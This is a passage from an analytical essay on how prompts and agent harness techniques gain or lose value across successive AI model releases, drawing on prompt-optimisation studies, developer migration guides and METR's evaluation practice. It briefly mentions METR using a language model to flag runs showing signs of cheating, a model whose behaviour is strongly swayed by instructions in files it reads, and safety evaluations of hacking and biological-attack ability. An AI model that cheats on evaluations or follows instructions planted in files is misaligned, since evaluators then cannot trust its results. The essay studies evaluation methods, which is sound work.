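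The refitted gain depends on who does the refitting. A tester who gives up too early counts the missing points as absorption, and so tends to understate mismatch. A tester who puts more work into the new version than went into the original may overstate mismatch, since the older model might have gained from that work too. Gains measured in points also shrink automatically near the top of a benchmark, so it helps to also calculate them as the share of failures eliminated.

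### A prompt that helped GPT-4o but not GPT-5

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared three prompts on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems. The first was the question alone, and the second added an instruction to think step by step. The third, which Khan calls "sculpting", told the model that it was a pure mathematical reasoning engine and that it must show its arithmetic, use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid outside common sense.

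| Prompt | GPT-4o mini (100 problems) | GPT-4o (100 problems) | GPT-5 (100 problems) | GPT-5 (1,317 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
| Sculpting | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

The sculpting prompt did better than the step-by-step prompt on GPT-4o but worse on GPT-5. Khan thinks its rules kept GPT-4o from adding false assumptions but made GPT-5 too literal. One problem asked for the price of a $40 shirt after a 25% discount and then another 10% off the sale price. With the sculpting prompt, GPT-5 stopped at $30 because the problem gave no dollar amount for the second discount.

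On the 100-problem sample, sculpting's original gain over the bare question was 9 points and its carried gain was 0. Khan didn't adapt the prompt to GPT-5, so the refitted gain is unknown. The step-by-step prompt is a crude substitute for a refitted prompt, because it is roughly sculpting without the prohibitions. It added 2 points, so of the 9 points lost, 2 would be due to mismatch and 7 to absorption.

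But GPT-5 missed only three problems with the bare question, so no prompt could have added more than 3 points. If we count failures instead, Sculpting cut GPT-4o's from 12 to 3, or by 75%, and the step-by-step prompt cut GPT-5's from 3 to 1, or by 67%. On that measure, nearly all of the loss is mismatch. On the full benchmark, the step-by-step prompt cut GPT-5's failures from 79 to 48, or by only 39%, which implies a different split. The benchmark is too close to saturation to separate the two kinds of loss.

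The study has other weaknesses. Each model answered each problem once per prompt, and sculpting's lead over the step-by-step prompt on GPT-4o comes from four problems. If the two prompts were equally good, four disagreements would all go the same way about one time in eight. In one example of the rules helping GPT-4o, the "wrong" answer continues the number sequence as printed, while the expected answer follows a rule that the printed numbers break. Khan also identifies the GPT-5 version as a preview from October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it's unclear which model produced the scores. The loss on GPT-5 across 1,317 problems is harder to attribute to chance, but it concerns one prompt and one kind of problem. Rudyk and colleagues' contrastive prompt helped GPT-4o slightly more than it helped GPT-4o's predecessor.

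### Prompts carried from one model to another

Other researchers have moved prompts between models on a larger scale, using software that tries many prompts and keeps the ones that score best. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, ran six of these methods on eight models, using 559 chess puzzles to search for prompts and another 559 to test them. Four models improved significantly with at least one method. The biggest gain was 7.6 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.

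They then gave the best prompt for one model, unchanged, to the others. Of 49 such transfers, 31 raised the score, 16 lowered it and 2 made no difference. The prompt that had helped Flash Lite so much lowered the scores of five of the other seven models. A prompt fitted to Jev 1.13, a system that just picks one of the legal moves, raised the scores of all seven other models by 0.2 to 3.1 points.

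Jev's prompt also shows that a refitted gain can be unreliable. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 3.1 points, while the best search run on DeepSeek itself added an average of 1.8. The formula therefore gives a mismatch of −1.3 points, which only means that the search missed a better prompt that already existed.

*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) comes closest to measuring mismatch directly. It searched for prompts that make a model's creative writing more varied. On Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, prompts found on Llama or Mistral models produced 64–67% of the diversity gain from prompts found on Qwen itself, so mismatch removed about a third of the gain. This result comes from one dataset and one search per source model, and the paper reports that a new search helped Qwen3-1.7B more than any other target model.

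In several other studies, the gains that carried over to another model were smaller or negative. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) fitted prompts to DeepSeek-V3 and found that they usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but less, and sometimes did worse than the starting prompt. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving a prompt to another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average on a test of whether one statement follows from another. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which the best order for the examples in a prompt on a model with 2.7 billion parameters bore almost no relation to the best order on one with 175 billion.

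Some parts of a prompt seem to transfer between models better than others. *APO-DD* (2026) tested prompts for sorting the messages in a busy chat into separate conversations, with the task instructions and the chat layout both tuned for a Qwen model. On a Gemma model, the tuned instructions still helped in all but one set-up, where they made no difference, but the tuned layout usually did worse than the original. The instructions contained detailed rules and a decision procedure, which are mostly information about the task that another model can also use.

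Cutting a prompt down to what one model needs can make it less likely to work on others. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts on one model and ran them on others. Many still worked, but the models that cut the most removed material that other models needed. A tester who trims a prompt for one model may therefore have to restore some of it for that model's successor.

These studies mostly move prompts between different companies' models. That shows how specific a prompt is to one model, but not how much value it loses from one version to the next. Successive models from one developer may share more of their training, in which case prompts would lose less value.

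The studies also suggest that refitting a prompt may not take much human skill. Lesort and colleagues' 141 searches and 24 baseline tests cost about $800, or roughly $5 each. Chess suits this kind of search because a computer can score every move. On tasks that only an expert can grade, a person would still have to do much of the refitting.

### What developers tell customers to delete

Developers now publish advice on which old instructions to drop. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns against carrying over every instruction from an older prompt. Earlier models needed more help to stay on track, so old prompts often spell out the process in too much detail. With GPT-5.5, the extra detail can narrow the model's search for a solution or make its answers mechanical. Khan reports something similar about sculpting.

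OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* recommends a sequence of tests that nearly matches the three measurements. The customer runs the old prompt on the old model, then on the new model, and later tests the new model with the smallest change that fixes an observed failure. To separate absorption from mismatch, the customer would only need to run a plain prompt on each model as well. Without those runs, the tests show whether the upgrade works, but not whether the old prompt still helps.

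OpenAI tells customers to avoid generic instructions such as "think step by step", but also to leave a working prompt alone unless tests reveal a problem. A complete rewrite makes it hard to find the cause of a new failure. Changes in default settings are another risk when switching models. GPT-5.4 commonly did no reasoning unless the customer asked for it, while GPT-5.6 reasons at a medium level by default. A tester who compared the two on their default settings would also be comparing different amounts of reasoning.

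New models also behave in new ways that require new instructions. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question, delegates less to helper agents than some customers want, and sometimes tests small changes too thoroughly. It also reacts more strongly to instructions in files it can read, so OpenAI strongly recommends checking old files for anything that might affect it. In a safety test, no user is there to answer questions, so a run that ends with one may count as a failure. A tester who reuses a harness that worked well for GPT-5.6 Sol would have to notice that Astra is stopping to ask questions and tell it to continue.

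In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic reports removing more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments in code by default, because older models often wrote incorrect ones. The new prompt tells it to match the surrounding code.

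If removing the instructions did not lower scores, the instructions' carried gain on those tests was about zero. That looks like absorption, but the 80% figure probably overstates how much know-how expired. Anthropic moved the instructions for reviewing and verifying code into separate files that Claude opens when it needs them, and kept the instructions for using tools in the tools' descriptions. Some of the deleted text was repetition. Coding tests also might not show the benefit of rules that prevent rare accidents, such as deleting a user's files.

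An earlier update was much smaller. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it cut 26 of the 188 lines in Claude Code's system prompt and added 7, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025). The big cut came ten months later, so instructions don't seem to become unnecessary at a steady rate, though Anthropic may have kept some out of caution after they stopped helping.

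Advice that is right for one model can be wrong for another. Willison reports from a session with the Claude Code team that examples in a system prompt are no longer best practice for Fable 5 or even Opus 4.8. Yet examples made up about 78% of the text in the chess prompts that helped Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite most. Both findings can be right, since Flash Lite is a cheap model and the tasks are very different.

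### Harness parts that stopped helping

Anthropic's engineers have described how, as their models improved, they removed parts of a harness that runs Claude for hours to build a complete application. They had found that Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work when it thought it was running out of context, which they call "context anxiety". Compaction didn't solve this, so they added context resets, in which the harness stops the agent and starts a fresh one with written notes on the state of the work.

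Anthropic released Opus 4.5 two months after Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the new model no longer wrapped up early and that the resets had become "dead weight". This is about as clear a case of absorption as there is, because the resets had nothing left to fix, although Anthropic gives no scores with and without them.

The harness also made the model work in sprints, building one feature at a time. Opus 4.6 came out a little over two months after Opus 4.5, and an engineer then removed the sprints. The new model built a music program in about four hours, including more than two hours of coherent work without sprints.

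Other parts kept their value. One was a planner, an agent that turns a short request into a detailed specification. Without it, Opus 4.6 started building at once and produced an application with fewer features. Another was an evaluator, an agent that tests the finished program and reports faults. It was no longer worth using on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably, but it still helped on harder ones. In the music program, for example, it found that the record button didn't record anything.

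The engineer couldn't tell in advance which parts of the harness had become unnecessary. Anthropic first tried to simplify it with radical cuts, but performance fell and it became hard to see which parts mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time and checked the results. Even after a model absorbs some techniques, somebody has to find out which ones are no longer needed.

Compaction, by contrast, became more useful with newer models. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives scores for three models using the same compaction set-up on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 improved with a larger budget and reached 68%. Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The later models are better at research in general, so compaction doesn't explain the whole rise. But the budget's different effects on Sonnet 4.5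 and Opus 4.5 fit Anthropic's explanation that newer models are better at choosing what to remember. A tester who gave up on compaction after trying it on Sonnet 4.5 would have been wrong two months later, when Opus 4.5 came out.

### Triframe's longer life

Triframe, the METR harness in which copies of the model propose and rate actions, has stayed useful across model releases. METR first built it for o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. GPT-5, released eleven months later, still did better with Triframe than with ReAct in METR's preliminary measurements.

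Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe. METR never fitted Triframe to Claude, so this result doesn't show that Triframe lost an earlier advantage. METR thinks of Triframe as suited to reasoning models in general more than to OpenAI's in particular. Opus 4.5 can also reason at length before it answers, so its result counts slightly against that view, though two models are too few to settle it. The results also don't show whether a version of Triframe adapted to Opus 4.5 would beat ReAct, and only that comparison could show whether Triframe suits Claude badly or Claude doesn't need it.

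The original gain is also hard to measure accurately in retrospect. When METR updated its task set in January 2026, it retested only 14 of its previous 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. METR had tested o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the model, but only with METR's old software. Measuring how quickly a technique loses value therefore requires testing it while the old model is still available.

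### Lifetimes and the pace of releases

In February 2026 a system by Johan Land scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, an ARC Prize benchmark of static puzzles. Nine days later Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think took the lead from it with 84.6%. This might suggest that harness work loses its value within days.

The two scores aren't cleanly comparable because they come from different underlying models. Land had built software around existing models, while Deep Think is a setting that spends extra computation on a problem. We can't tell from Deep Think's score how much Land's methods would add to it, whether carried over or refitted. They might add nothing or raise its score well past 84.6%. The nine-day gap does show how briefly a harness builder may hold a record, though its length also depends on when the two teams happened to publish.

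A model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for a median of about seven weeks. The context resets were useful for about eight weeks and the sprints for about ten, counting from the release of the model that needed them to the release of the model that didn't. A tester who always examines the best model therefore has little time to benefit from such know-how. A tester who follows a single company has longer, because the new leader often comes from a competitor.

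A new leading model doesn't make every technique obsolete, though. Triframe was still useful for GPT-5 after eleven months, and compaction became more useful with each of two Claude releases. Retained reasoning and compaction together helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 and later helped GPT-6 Astra.

Averaging these lifetimes into a rate, such as "elicitation know-how loses half its value in a year", would be a mistake. There are only a handful of cases, and engineers are more likely to write about a part they removed than one they kept. Triframe's lifetime hasn't ended, so its eleven months are a minimum. The resets could only prove unnecessary when a new model came out, so their measured lifetime partly reflects Anthropic's release schedule. Most of the cases also lack at least one of the three gains. Even if every case had all three, a rate for coding harnesses might not hold for prompts,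 or for tests of whether a model can help with a biological attack.

### What expires and what lasts

Facts about one model's quirks lose their value fastest. A tester who knew that Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work early had an advantage for a few weeks. A tester who knew which default settings had changed in GPT-5.6 had an advantage until she moved to another model. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish many of these facts, which shortens the advantage because outsiders can look them up.

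Knowledge of the task probably stays useful longer than knowledge of a particular model. The chat-sorting instructions still helped a model from another company, and a description of what counts as a successful network break-in will be just as accurate next year.

Methods for finding out what a model needs seem to last longest. Anthropic's list of lessons worth carrying forward includes reading the records of realistic runs and re-examining the harness whenever a new model arrives. METR did something similar when it compared Claude Code and Codex with its own harnesses. It first read the runs from tasks where the developers' harnesses did much worse. In some of them, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR corrected the scores. METR could do all this without knowing anything about Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 in advance.

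Checking for lost context is a similar habit. The tester reads what the model received before a bad decision to see whether it still included the password, plan or error message the model needed. This check would have exposed the problem with ARC Prize's harness on any model that relied on its earlier reasoning. No study has followed testers across several generations of models to see which of their skills stayed useful, so the evidence for these methods is their repeated use by different teams.

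Software is starting to do some of this work too. Anthropic offers a command that trims a customer's old instruction files, and OpenAI has a migration tool that lets Codex adapt a project to GPT-6. Anyone who can type a command can therefore use part of the developer's know-how. But these tools are meant for ordinary customers, and a tool that makes a coding assistant work well may not help someone measure hacking ability. METR already uses a language model to scan every run for signs of cheating, and people then review the runs it flags. If models also become good at spotting spurious failures, testers may need less skill even at reading transcripts.
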